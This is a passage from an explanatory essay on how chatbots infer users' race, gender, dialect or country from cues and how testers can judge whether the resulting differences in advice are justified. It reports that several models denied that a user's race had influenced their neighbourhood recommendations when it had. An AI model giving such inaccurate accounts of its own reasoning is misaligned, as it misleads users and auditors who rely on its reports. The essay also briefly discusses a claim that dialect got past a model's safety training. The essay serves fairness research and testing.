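The other explanation is that each cue also changes other features of the prompt. For example, an earlier conversation makes the prompt several times longer, and AAVE tends to lower the prompt's score on a standard formula for reading difficulty. The kind of cue accounted for 45% of the variation in that score.

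OLMo's results are the best evidence for the second explanation. It never identified an AAVE speaker as Black, yet its answers to the AAVE questions differed from its answers to the originals by 4% to 8% on average, the largest dialect effect in any of the three models. The researchers conclude that a cue can change an answer through its linguistic form without any measurable inference about race.

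That is plausible, but asking for a probability would have been more informative than forcing a choice. If AAVE raised the probability that a user was Black from 13% to 40%, "White" might still be the best guess, even though a model that used the probability would have good reason to change its answer to the user. The instructions also told the models to choose whichever race was more plausible given language patterns in the US population, which may have encouraged them to answer "White".

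The researchers also tested whether a model's guess about race predicts its advice. When they held the question, the actual cue and the reading difficulty constant, the guess significantly predicted the advice in seven of the nine sets of results, and reading difficulty did in all nine. For GPT-5.2, the guess mattered only for salaries, which were about $1,240 higher when the model guessed that the user was Black. However, an appendix weakens this evidence because it repeats the analysis and marks only three of the nine effects as significant, none of them for GPT-5.2.

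A separate analysis of the AAVE questions gives much larger figures. Llama's recommended salary was about $11,000 lower when it identified the speaker as Black, while GPT-5.2's was about $6,200 higher. But this analysis compares different questions, so Llama's lower figure might only reflect a tendency to guess "Black" more often when the question concerned a lower-paid job.

### What changes when someone rewrites a question in dialect

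The results for dialect differed the most from those for the other cues, perhaps partly because of how the prompts were rewritten in dialect. Tonneau and colleagues rewrote theirs more carefully than Jin and colleagues, whose rewrites lengthened the prompts. A native speaker of AAVE checked all 546 phrases used to build Tonneau and colleagues' questions and corrected two. The rewriting left every number unchanged, and the typical question stayed the same length.

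Some rewrites change more than the dialect. "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" became "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days." In AAVE, "done" often marks a completed event, so a model might conclude that the weight loss was over, which affects whether the user should see a doctor. In another question, "bruising easily" became "bruizin' easy". The "z" is not part of AAVE grammar, and a model might react to the misspelling. Some rewrites also replaced place names with nicknames, such as "Chi-Town" for Chicago, which makes the question more informal.

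Register, or the level of formality, is a bigger problem in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), which compares dialect with declared identity. Its two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, had to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion or politics. In one condition, the user introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other, he wrote the instruction in AAVE, Singaporean English or Standard American English without introducing himself.

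Two cues to the same group had opposite effects, though both differences were under 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stating that the user was Black made the responses slightly less negative than stating that he was White, but writing in AAVE made them slightly more negative than writing in Standard American English. The AAVE instruction also began with "Yo" and asked for a "quick lil'" response, so the model may have been blunter because the user was informal, not because of the dialect. Testing an equally casual instruction in Standard American English would separate these explanations.

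Haq and Saldías also report that Gemma refused far less often when the user wrote in dialect than when he declared an identity, and they interpret this as dialect getting past the model's safety training. I think most of the gap probably comes from the introduction that declared the identity, which may have confused the model about what it should complete. About 98% of the refusals they counted were responses such as a request for the full prompt. Gemma gave such responses to more than a quarter of the declarations that the user was Black, about 19% of the other declarations, about 5% of the AAVE instructions and about 4% of the plain English instructions with no introduction. Dialect therefore made little difference compared with plain English. The higher rate for users who declared they were Black still suggests that the declared race mattered.

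To isolate the effect of a dialect, researchers need several independent rewrites by native speakers, with normal spelling and a casual standard version for comparison. A non-standard dialect that doesn't suggest the same race, such as Appalachian English, would also help. If it changed the answers in the same way as AAVE, the model would probably be reacting to non-standard English in general. If only AAVE changed them, it would be more likely that the model was inferring race, although an association with particular AAVE phrases could have the same result.

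### Conversations and their topics

Earlier conversations differ in more ways than dialects do, because people choose what to talk about as well as how to say it. Kearney and colleagues placed 8,011 real chatbot conversations before their questions and recorded how likely Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B were to answer "yes". They counted a model as sensitive to a group on a question if its answers for that group differed significantly from its answers for a reference group, such as White users. In some subject areas, the models were sensitive to race, gender or age on more than half of the questions. The models also recommended lower salaries to non-White users and higher ones to women.

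These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary questions receive different answers. With thousands of conversations, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. Kearney and colleagues also selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence is most likely to change the answer. And they attributed the differences to the way people write, although they hadn't held the topic of conversation constant.

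In the 2026 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgeting or looking for work. Younger people talk to chatbots about job searches more often than older people, which helps explain why the model recommends slightly lower salaries to them. A model could therefore give different advice to two age groups without estimating anyone's age.

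The researchers also compared pairs of users who shared a topic, a demographic group, both or neither. The figures are the average differences between the salaries that Gemma 3 12B recommended to the two users in each pair.

| | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added $194 to the typical difference among users from the same group, while changing the group added only $25 among users discussing the same topic. Most of the difference remained even when both group and topic matched, so other details of the conversation must matter too.

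Topic explains only part of the demographic features' influence on the advice, though. When the researchers added topic to their statistical model, that influence fell by a median of about 15%. The rest might come from style, from details that broad topic categories miss, or from some inference about the user.

A supporter of the evidential view might defend part of the topic effect by arguing that someone who has been looking for work may have less bargaining power, which could affect what salary it is wise to request. But users who had talked about pets or adventurous holidays were also more likely to be told to see a doctor about the same symptoms, and it is hard to think of a feature that would justify this. Such topic effects also help explain why conversations and names disagreed in the study by Tonneau and colleagues, because a conversation about car repairs can have the same topic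 effect whoever wrote it.

### Cues to a country

Race and gender shouldn't have affected the answers in most of these experiments. The closest study of a feature that should affect the answer is by Miao and colleagues. They wrote conversations containing incidental cues to one of ten countries, such as a phone number in the local format or the name of a shop like Fnac in France. Each conversation ended with a question about a picture, such as what temperature a thermometer showed. The right answer used the country's units or currency.

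The best model from each of four families named the user's country correctly about 80% of the time with one cue and almost always with two. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. The prompt told them to suit the answer to the user's background, so deliberate neutrality doesn't explain the gap. It narrowed in every family except Llama when the user stated the country, and nearly closed in the larger models when they were told to work out the country before answering. These models could make a legitimate inference from incidental cues but often failed to use it when choosing units.

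The study also included questions without a single right answer, such as whether a picture shows afternoon or evening. For these, Miao and colleagues counted how often a cue changed the answer the model gave in a neutral conversation. In Qwen3-VL 32B, shop names and similar details changed 5.6% of the answers, while "I am from" followed by the country changed only 2.6%. If the details had worked only by suggesting the country, stating the country should have changed at least as many answers, so some of their effect was probably a reaction to the words themselves. The other two models they report had no clear gap of this kind.

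None of this tests whether a shop name and a phone number shift the answers to each question in the same way. A researcher could test this by adapting the method of *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), which adds single words such as "Paris", "Euro" or "Baguette" to a prompt to see which ones lead a model to answer for France. Comparing each word with its American counterpart, such as "Paris" with "New York" and "Euro" with "Dollar", would cancel out the baseline and the format. Half of the questions would have answers that depend on the country, such as what the emergency number is, and half would have answers that don't, such as whether vaccines cause autism.

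If the model used the words as evidence of the user's country, their effects should correlate strongly on the first half and disappear on the second. The questions would have to avoid the subject of the cue, because "Baguette" could change a lunch suggestion without affecting the model's estimate of the user's country.

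## Whether the response matches the strength of the evidence

A model can infer the right feature from a cue, respond consistently to every cue to that feature, and still react too strongly or too weakly. Suppose half of the people who write to a chatbot in Nigerian English live in Nigeria. The chatbot raises its estimate much too far if it treats the dialect as proof that a user lives there, and not far enough if it raises the probability only from 2% to 5%. To check the size of an inference, a tester has to compare the probability the model gives the feature with the share of users showing the cue who have that feature.

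### Reading a probability from a response

The simplest way to get the model's probability is to ask for it, but the stated figure may not match the model's other answers. In the experiments by Vitali and Banaji, for example, some of the models' final probabilities conflicted with their own estimates of the evidence. A tester can also work backwards from the responses. If the average answer moves in proportion to the probability of the feature, then

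implied probability = (answer with the cue − answer without the feature) ÷ (answer with the feature − answer without the feature)

The answers with and without the feature come from users who have stated it outright.

Suppose an online shop sells only to Nigeria and the United States, and its chatbot estimates the postage before customers give an address. It quotes $30 to customers who say they live in Nigeria and $10 to those who say the United States. Customers who write in Nigerian English and don't mention a country get an average estimate of $28. The implied probability that they live in Nigeria is (28 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10), or 90%. If only half of them do, the average should be $20, so the chatbot overestimates their postage by $8 on average.

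This calculation works for estimates but not for choices. If the chatbot has to pick one currency, naira is the better choice whether the probability is 51% or 99%, so picking it every time doesn't show that the chatbot is overconfident. Similarly, if a model hedges only when its probability is below some threshold, its hedging shows only which side of the threshold the probability is on.

A tester also can't tell from one cue whether a model is generally overconfident. That requires checking whether its probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the claims it rates 70% likely are true. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, ran this check on WRU, a program that uses US Census data to estimate people's race from their surnames. They compared its estimates with the race that 17,998 North Carolina voters reported when they registered.

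| Probability of the likeliest race | Average probability | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 49.4% | 35.9% |
| 60–80% | 69.3% | 47.6% |
| 80–90% | 85.8% | 77.4% |
| 90–100% | 93.9% | 93.0% |

WRU was badly overconfident except when it was nearly certain. But this doesn't necessarily mean the Census data are wrong about surnames, because the voters weren't a random sample of Americans.

### Whose base rate

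Pipal and colleagues deliberately chose 5,000 White, 5,000 Black, 5,000 Hispanic and 2,998 Asian voters. By the figures they use, the national population has 61 White people for every 13 Black people. If a surname's bearers nationally are 70% White and 30% Black, the odds that a bearer is White are 70 to 30, or about 2.3, while the national odds without the name are 61 to 13, or about 4.7. The name halves the odds that someone is White. In a sample with equal numbers of Black and White voters, it should lower the probability that a voter is White from 50% to about 33%. A program that used the national base rate would label voters with this name White with 70% confidence, but only about a third of them would be White.

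Which program is more accurate can even depend on the population. WRU correctly classified 63.5% of the voters in the sample, while rethnicity, which uses spelling patterns in the full name, correctly classified 73.7%. When Pipal and colleagues reweighted the results to match the US population, WRU's accuracy rose to 80.1% and rethnicity's fell to 70.4%. Despite its higher overall accuracy after reweighting, WRU labelled 82% of Black voters White.

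The reliability of a language model's guess from a name also depends on how common the group is. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, labelled a voter Black from the name, it was right 95.8% of the time. It gave that label to 16.8% of Black voters and 0.3% of White voters, a likelihood ratio of about 56. In a town that is 2% Black and 98% White, the same label would be right only about half the time.

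The base rate should come from the people about whom the model will make the inference. For a chatbot, those are the people who send this kind of request to this service. A country's population is a poor substitute if the service has users all over the world, and the people who wrote the training text are a worse one. A narrower group is usually better, because people who ask about visas may differ from the chatbot's other users, but it must include enough cases for the developer to estimate the rate.

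The likelihood ratio can also differ between the training data and the users. In the football example, 95% of Americans and 10% of everyone else typed "color", and 60% of the users were American. Suppose those spelling rates came from the training text, but most users outside America now have phones that default to American spelling, so 60% of them type "color" too. The likelihood ratio falls from 9.5 to about 1.6, and the probability that someone who types "color" is American falls from 93% to 70%. A model that relied on the old ratio would be much too confident, even though its base rate was right and it had learned a real pattern. This particular change would not affect an invariant model.

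A developer could re-estimate the ratio by counting how often users who have stated their country use each spelling. Users who never mention their country may differ from those who do, but they are probably more like them than like the people who wrote old web pages.

### Adding an address to a surname

Researchers often want to compare racial groups when their records contain only names and addresses. The standard American method is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which combines what a surname suggests about race with what the address suggests. For a race r, a surname s and a place g,

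P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r)

The first term is the share of people with the surname who are of that race. The second is the share of people of that race who live in the place. The symbol ∝ means one calculates the product for every race and then scales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose someone has the surname whose bearers are 70% White and 30% Black, and lives in a neighbourhood that contains 1 in 10,000 of the country's White people and 6 in 10,000 of its Black people. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each race gives a White-to-Black ratio of 70 × 1 to 30 × 6, or 70 to 180. The address therefore raises the probability that this person is Black from 30% to 72%.

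In North Carolina, adding the county raised the accuracy of the surname method from 63.5% to 70.7%. Using the census tract instead, a much smaller area, raised it to 74.1%. The formula assumes that within each race, surname is unrelated to where people live, which is only roughly true.

Pipal and colleagues then added a language model's guess as a third piece of evidence. They gave each voter's full name to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Haiku, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024. For half of the voters, they measured how often members of each group received each answer, including refusals. They then used these rates to update the BISG probabilities for the other half. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to between 77.9% and 79.4%, depending on the model.

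But the probabilities became overconfident because the update counted the surname twice, once through BISG and again through the language model. Suppose a surname has a likelihood ratio of 4 for a group with a base rate of 20%. The surname should raise the probability to 50%. If someone then treats a model's guess from that surname alone as independent evidence with a ratio of 4, the probability rises to 80%.

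A chatbot could make the same mistake with a user called Seán Murphy. Both parts of his name suggest Ireland, but someone with one Irish name is much more likely than other people to have another. The two names together are therefore weaker evidence than multiplying their separate ratios would imply.

### Better guesses and worse comparisons

To avoid counting the surname twice, Pipal and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted race directly from the BISG probabilities and the language model's answer. They fitted it on one half of the voters and tested it on the other. The fitted model was 77.4% accurate with BISG alone and 81.4% accurate when Gemini's answers were added.

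The researchers also used the probabilities to estimate two differences between Black and White voters. They did this with BIRDiE, a method that models race and the outcome together instead of giving each person a single label. In the sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 percentage points, and White voters were 4.3 years older on average. The age errors for Haiku and Gemini in the table are calculated from published differences.

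| Probabilities given to BIRDiE | Accuracy for individuals | Error in registration gap | Error in age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BISG | 74.1% | 2.0 points | 0.5 years |
| Calibrated BISG | 77.4% | 10.3 points | 3.9 years |
| Calibrated, with Haiku | 80.0% | 6.6 points | 6.3 years |
| Calibrated, with Gemini | 81.4% | 6.2 points | 5.0 years |
| Calibrated, with Qwen | 79.9% | 7.8 points | 4.6 years |

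Every calibrated combination was better than the original method at guessing an individual's race and worse at estimating both gaps. This is possible because accuracy depends on how many mistakes a method makes, while the error in a gap also depends on which people it gets wrong.

Imagine 100 Black and 100 White voters. In each group, half are 30 and half are 70, so the average age is 50. One method correctly labels the race of 70% of each group at both ages, so the people it labels Black and the people it labels White also have an average age of 50. A second method also uses first names. It correctly labels 80% of White voters at both ages and 45 of the 50 younger Black voters, but only 35 of the 50 older ones, whose names are less distinctive. Its overall accuracy is higher, at 80%, but the people it labels Black have an average age of 48 and the people it labels White have an average age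 of 52, a four-year gap that doesn't exist among the voters.

BIRDiE is more sophisticated than this, but it also relies on the assumption that, among people of the same race in the same place, the evidence about race is unrelated to the outcome. First names might violate that assumption because fashions in names change. But they can't explain the whole result, because calibrating BISG without first names also increased both errors. Pipal and colleagues don't establish the cause.

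The result matters to anyone who audits a chatbot by inferring users' race from their names. When Pipal and colleagues gave each voter the most likely label, every method understated the registration gap, by 36% to 65%. An auditor who did the same might conclude that a chatbot treats two groups more similarly than it does. Dropping the uncertain names may not help either. Haiku left about half of the voters unlabeled, including many older Black voters, and its labels overstated the age gap by six years.

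### Stereotypes that exaggerate a real difference

People can also misjudge the size of a difference that really exists. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, propose that when people think about a group, they most easily recall whatever distinguishes it from some other group, and so overestimate how common that is. One version of their theory is

believed share ∝ true share × (share in the group ÷ share in the comparison group)^θ

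The number θ measures how strongly people exaggerate. If it is 0, their beliefs are accurate.

The main example is the stereotype that people in Florida are old. About 17% of Floridians were 65 or older at the 2010 census. Suppose the figure elsewhere was 13%, and let the exponent θ be 3. The weight for older people is 17 × (17 ÷ 13)³, or about 38, and the weight for everyone else is 83 × (83 ÷ 87)³, or about 72. The believed share of older people is then 38 ÷ (38 + 72), or about 35%, which is about twice the true figure.

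When θ is 1, the formula is equivalent to counting the evidence twice. The odds that someone outside Florida is 65 or older are 13 to 87, and learning that they live in Florida multiplies those odds by about 1.37. Multiplying once gives the correct share of 17%, and multiplying again gives the believed share of 22%. A person or a model with this bias can therefore adjust an estimate in the right direction but by too much.

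The theory predicts that stereotypes are least accurate when two groups are similar and differ mainly in something rare. For example, people think of the Irish as red-haired, although only about 10% of them are. In an experiment by Bordalo and colleagues, people's estimates about the same set of objects changed with the comparison set, moving towards whatever made the first set distinctive. The researchers also found that Americans exaggerated the differences between Democrats' and Republicans' opinions. But in the earlier research they review, many studies found that beliefs about race and gender were roughly accurate, while the evidence of exaggeration was stronger for age and politics.

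The theory is about human memory, so it doesn't automatically apply to language models. A model could still acquire the same bias if people write more about what distinguishes a group than about what it shares with everyone else. To test this, researchers could ask a model how common various traits are in different groups, compare its answers with official statistics, and check whether it overestimates most where the ratio in the formula is highest.

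In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2025) study what happens when people engage in statistical discrimination based on a false belief about how group membership relates to something relevant, such as productivity.

In the earlier example of Phelps's formula, two applicants from groups with average skills of 60 and 50 both scored 70 on a test, and an employer who knew these averages estimated their skills at 65 and 60. An employer who wrongly thought the second group's average was 40 would estimate the second applicant's skill at 55. The gap would be 10 points instead of 5. An observer who assumed the employer's beliefs were accurate would wrongly attribute the extra 5 points to dislike.

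This assumption is common. Bohren and colleagues reviewed economists' empirical research on discrimination from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% of the papers considered inaccurate beliefs. Inaccurate beliefs call for a different remedy than dislike does, because correct figures could help a mistaken employer but not one who simply dislikes the group.

### Recommending a university or a neighbourhood

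In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) studied requests for which it's hard to say how much a user's race should matter. They sent about 120,000 artificial requests to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all since superseded. The simulated users asked which American universities to consider, or where to live in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some requests didn't indicate race. Others used grammar associated with Black, White, Hispanic or Asian Americans, mentioned an activity or organisation associated with one of those groups, or stated the user's race, as in "keep in mind, I am Black".

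The researchers used government statistics to find the share of students or residents in each recommended place who were of the user's race. For users who weren't White, stating their race raised this share the most. Mentioning something associated with their racial group had a smaller but consistently significant effect. Dialect had a minimal effect that was only sometimes significant.

This order fits the strength of the evidence, since people of any race can play basketball but few would lie about their own race to get advice on universities. The order alone doesn't show that the sizes were right. The formula for implied probability doesn't apply here, because "keep in mind" is also an instruction to use the information.

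Even when a user's race is certain, a model can infer too much from it. Kantharuban and colleagues measured how varied models' neighbourhood recommendations were, on a scale from 0, if the model always named the same neighbourhood, to 1, if it named every neighbourhood equally often. For users who had stated their race, the models scored between 0.11 and 0.62. Each group's actual spread across neighbourhoods scored between 0.77 and 0.87. Llama 3.1 70B's recommendations to Black users scored lowest, and the neighbourhoods it named contained only 7.8% of the cities' Black residents.

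Some of this narrowness has nothing to do with race. The same model scored only 0.22 for White users, and any adviser who names a few good places will offer less variety than a whole city does. It would be fairer to compare against the model's recommendations to users who gave no indication of race, but the published table doesn't include them. Still, Llama's advice to Black users was only half as varied by this measure as its advice to White users, so saying they were Black apparently narrowed their choices further.

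The researchers then asked each model whether the user's race had influenced the recommendations. When users hadn't stated their race, the models answered yes in at most 7.7% of cases. The table gives the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that three of the models recommended to Black users.

| Model | No indication of race | Race indicated, influence denied | Race indicated, influence admitted |
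|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |

The models' output acknowledged the influence when it was largest, but its denials were unreliable. Kantharuban and colleagues write that recommendations to users who weren't White were significantly biased in every model, even when its output denied this. That is slightly too strong, because when GPT-4o Mini's output denied the influence, the universities it recommended to Black users were 11.18% Black on average, compared with 11.17% when it had no indication of race. These are also averages, so some individual denials may have been true. Still, a tester can't rely on a model's account of whether a cue affected its answer, and should run the request without the cue instead.

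### From a background to a preference

Recommendations often depend on two inferences, one from the cue to the user's background and another from that background to what the user wants. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that when a prompt included a name, language models made significant assumptions about the user's cultural identity, across several cultures. A chatbot may store the name in memory, so the same assumption could affect many later answers.

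Even an accurate assumption about someone's background can be weak evidence of what they want. Suppose 90% of users with a certain name come from Japanese families. Among users who ask for gift ideas, 20% of those from Japanese families want something connected with Japan, compared with 5% of everyone else. The probability that a user with this name who asks for gift ideas wants something connected with Japan is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 18.5%. A list with one Japanese item in five would be reasonable, but a list of five Japanese items would not, even though the model would probably be right about the user's family.

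Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, measured a similar effect for dialect. They gave six open models lists of 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants and asked for the best 20, using 30 questions written in Southern American English, Indian English and a mixture of Hindi and English. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, chose an average of 5.9 more Indian restaurants for the Hindi-English questions than for those in Southern American English, and 3.8 more for the Indian English questions.

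A tester can partly judge these effects without knowing the right number of Indian restaurants. Using Hindi words is probably at least as good evidence of an Indian background as using Indian English grammar, so it should have at least as large an effect. It did in Llama 3.1 70B, but Mistral Small 3.1 chose more Indian restaurants for Indian English than for English mixed with Hindi, which is hard to explain as a sensible response to the evidence.

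OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were the least sensitive. The larger one showed no significant differences between dialects, and the smaller one chose fewer Indian restaurants for the Hindi-English questions than for the American ones. Venkateswaran and colleagues suggest that these models reason better and so recognise that the questions mean the same thing. But they discarded any response that didn't name exactly 20 restaurants. Judging by their test statistics, they seem to have kept far fewer responses from the gpt-oss models, so the tests may have missed smaller differences.

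The questions also differed slightly in meaning. In one example, a hungry user who wanted "a good place to eat" became someone "dying of hunger" who wanted "tasty food". Indian restaurants had an unusually high base rate in the lists, making up half of the entries but only about 6% of the restaurants that the source dataset labels Indian or American. The effect of 5.9 restaurants out of 20 might be much smaller with an ordinary list.

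Deciding whether even that effect was too large would require asking people who write this way what they wanted to eat. A shift of 5.9 might be too small if most of them wanted Indian food, but it would be a stereotype if they mostly wanted what everyone else wanted.

### The guess a model makes without a cue

If a developer responds to these uncertainties by making the model ignore such cues, the model still has to recommend something, and its answer will suit some users better than others.

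Removing indications of race from the requests removed the racial stereotypes, but Kantharuban and colleagues found that the results then most resembled those for White users. The neighbourhoods that GPT-4o recommended were 39.2% White on average when the request gave no indication of race, and 39.3% White for White users when it denied considering race. White users therefore got much the same list whether or not they mentioned their race, while other users had to say more about themselves to get recommendations that reflected their background.

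That doesn't prove the default list was bad. A Black student with excellent grades may want the same universities as a White student with the same grades, and the share of students of the user's race is a crude measure of how suitable a university is. A supporter of invariance can also argue that giving everyone the same list is fair even if it suits some people better. But the list isn't neutral, because a model that ignores a cue answers as if the user were typical, and what it treats as typical comes from its training.

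An older study, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), found the same kind of default in OpenAI's GPT models. When the prompt specified no cultural identity, their answers to survey questions about values tended to resemble those of people in Western countries. Specifying an identity usually brought the answers closer to those of people who share it, but in 19% to 29% of countries and territories it didn't help or made the match worse. A model that overreacts to a stated country may represent its people's values no more accurately than a model that ignores it.

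## Judging two flagged differences from start to finish

Companies that release chatbots have to decide which differences in how a chatbot treats its users count as faults. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that OpenAI uses for this. "First-person" fairness here means fairness towards the person using the chatbot, rather than towards someone whom the user is assessing with it, such as a job applicant or borrower.

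### How two evaluations draw the line

The researchers had the chatbot answer the opening messages of real conversations again, changing only the user's stored name. They then gave pairs of responses to GPT-4o, which listed the differences in plain language, such as more technical vocabulary for one group. GPT-4o also judged separately whether giving one response to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and only this judgement affects the stereotype score. ChatGPT wrote more stories with female main characters for users with female-sounding names, which OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) lists among the differences that some users might welcome and others might not.

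The score also has to allow for chance. One user asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects to "Anthony" 95% of the time and to "Ashley" about half of the time. If it had suggested engineering to each of them half of the time, a quarter of the pairs of responses would still have matched the stereotype by chance, with teaching for Ashley and engineering for Anthony, and another quarter would have reversed it. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the reversed share from the stereotypical share. The result is about 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.05, or 45 percentage points, for the actual responses and zero for identical treatment.

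When the researchers told GPT-4o which response had gone to which group, it labelled nearly any difference harmful, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. So they hid who had received which response and asked which one would be stereotypical for each group. Human raters agreed with these labels more than 90% of the time for gender but less often for race, so the study's low rates of racial stereotyping are less reliable.

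The study covered six models, all now old. GPT-4o classified about 0.1% of cases overall as showing harmful stereotypes. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate, and older models reached about 1% in some domains, while the newer models stayed below 1% on all 66 tasks. Requests to write a story produced the most stereotypes. An average of 0.1% can hide large effects on particular requests. The average would be the same if one request in 450 behaved like the "ece" question and names made no difference to the rest. In 2026, OpenAI still listed a first-person fairness evaluation in its documentation for GPT-5.5.

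This score includes no penalty for failing to adapt, so a chatbot that ignored everything it knew about its users would get a perfect score of zero. Yet a name is some evidence of what "ece" means, since most early-childhood teachers are women and most electrical engineers are men. A chatbot that asked which subject the user meant would also score zero and would help Ashley whichever subject she was studying.

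Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, test eight models that accept speech for both kinds of failure. To test for stereotyping, they play a remark in a synthetic voice and have the model choose how the speaker would continue. One continuation fits a stereotype about the speaker's age or gender and the other goes against it, and ideally the model chooses each half the time. To test personalisation, they tell the model to suit its answer to the speaker, for instance by choosing between the men's and women's versions of a watch. They count using age or gender as appropriate only when the user asks for it.

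An even split can mean that a model failed to detect the cue. Mistral's Voxtral recognised only 13% of the elderly voices when asked, and it chose the stereotypical continuation for elderly speakers 49% of the time. That share rose to 76% when the prompt stated the speaker's age in words. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni recognised 88% of the elderly voices but chose the stereotypical continuation only 53% of the time, and stating the age raised that share to 85%.

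Qwen3-Omni also recognised men's voices but often failed to adapt its answers to them. It identified 96% of the male voices in the personalisation questions, but when told to suit its answer to the voice, it chose the man's version only 40% of the time. It chose that version 25% of the time from a transcript alone, so hearing the voice added only 15 percentage points. Stating the speaker's gender raised the figure to 98%. A test for stereotypes alone would have missed this failure. Across the eight models, those that stereotyped less by gender also tended to personalise less.

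Someone who needs an ambulance won't ask the chatbot to take their dialect into account. This is a weakness of the rule that personalisation is appropriate only on request, though the rule is easy to apply and spares users unwanted guesses. Ambilduke and colleagues note that one other speech benchmark rewards answers tailored to the speaker's gender without a request, and that another rewards copying the speaker's accent. They left accent out of their own tests of stereotyping and personalisation because it is hard to say how a model should adapt to an accent without making assumptions about the speaker's background. When a cue suggests a country, a tester therefore has to look at the particular difference.

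### A British word and an emergency number

Suppose a tester finds that the chatbot in the ambulance example gives 999 far more often when users write "ring" than when they write "call". (All figures in this and later cases are invented.) Before anyone runs another test, the developer says the model is using "ring" as evidence that the user is in the UK.

The tester writes new prompts about reporting a fire and runs each 200 times. In some, the user names a city. In others, the user says "call" but has mentioned a £400 sofa earlier in the conversation. The tester also asks the model how likely each user is to be in the UK, and compares its estimates with a count of users who have stated their country.

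| Message | 999 given, no city stated | 999 given, "I'm in Leeds" | 999 given, "I'm in Boston" | Model's probability of UK | Actual share in UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "call" | 4% | 100% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| "ring" | 94% | 100% | 1% | 80% | 77% |
| "call", after a price in pounds | 96% | 100% | 0% | 85% | 82% |

When the user states no city, "ring" raises the share of replies with 999 by 90 percentage points. The standard error of a rate p over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which measures how much the rate would vary between repeated batches of runs. With 200 runs, it is about 3.5 points for a rate of 50% and smaller for rates near 0% or 100%. The standard error of this difference is about 2 points, so random variation can't explain it. The price in pounds has much the same effect as "ring", and the two cues share only the country they suggest. A sofa priced in dollars leaves the rate at 3%,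 so the model isn't reacting to the mention of a price.

In the Leeds column, the wording makes no difference, as expected if the model was using it only to estimate the country. In the Boston column, "ring" produced 999 in two replies out of 200 and "call" in none, a gap that chance could easily produce. Even a cell with no failures doesn't prove that the model never fails. If it gave the wrong number 1.5% of the time, about one in twenty batches of 200 replies would still contain no mistakes. For an emergency number, the tester should run the Leeds and Boston prompts thousands of times.

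The last two columns show that the model's probabilities are about right. With the earlier penalties for errors, the model should give both numbers at a probability of 77%, and nearly all of its replies to "ring" that included 999 also included 911. The developer can therefore leave this difference alone.

### A name and a salary

In the earlier salary example, software engineers in Dublin got a figure €3,000 lower if they signed as Siobhán than if they signed as Seán. Suppose the developer says the name is evidence of experience, because women in the profession have spent fewer years in it on average.

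If so, stating the engineer's experience should remove the gap. The tester adds it to the message, along with everything else that sets the pay: the engineer's skills, seniority and hours, the employer, and the employer's advertised range. In another version, the tester keeps these details but replaces the signature with a mention that the user plays for a men's or a women's hockey team. Each figure is an average over 200 runs.

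| | Name, with job and city | Name, with everything that sets pay | Hockey team, with everything that sets pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | €60,000 | €63,200 | €62,400 |
| Woman | €57,000 | €60,600 | €63,900 |
| Woman minus man | −€3,000 | −€2,600 | +€1,500 |
| Standard error of the gap | €600 | €400 | €400 |

The first column fits the developer's explanation, because a message that states only the job and city leaves the engineer's experience unknown. The second column doesn't, because the message now states how experienced Siobhán is and the model still recommends €2,600 less. The gap is €400 smaller than before, but the standard error of that change is about €720, so the tester can't tell whether the extra details reduced the gap.

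The hockey column makes it difficult for the developer to attribute the difference to something the tester left out, such as how hard the engineer is willing to negotiate. In that column, women who reveal their gender by mentioning a team are told to ask for €1,500 *more* than men, and no single estimate of how women negotiate would lower one figure and raise the other.

The tester should repeat the comparison with other names before attributing the difference to gender, because people called Siobhán and Seán may also differ in typical age. The verdict is the same either way, because once a message contains everything that sets the pay, neither name is evidence of anything that should change the advice.

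The developer should therefore keep the name from affecting the salary advice. The easiest way is to withhold the user's stored name when the question is about pay, but the hockey team, or a name in the message itself, could still affect the advice. Training the model to give equivalent advice for both members of such pairs would cover more cases. The developer would then need to test the model on names and hobbies that weren't part of the training.

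### The right inference held too confidently

A difference can pass most of these tests and still be a mistake. Imagine another chatbot that matches the first in all three columns for 999 but leaves out 911 whenever a user writes "ring" and states no city. When the tester asks, it gives a 99% probability that such a user is in the UK, but the true share is still 77%.

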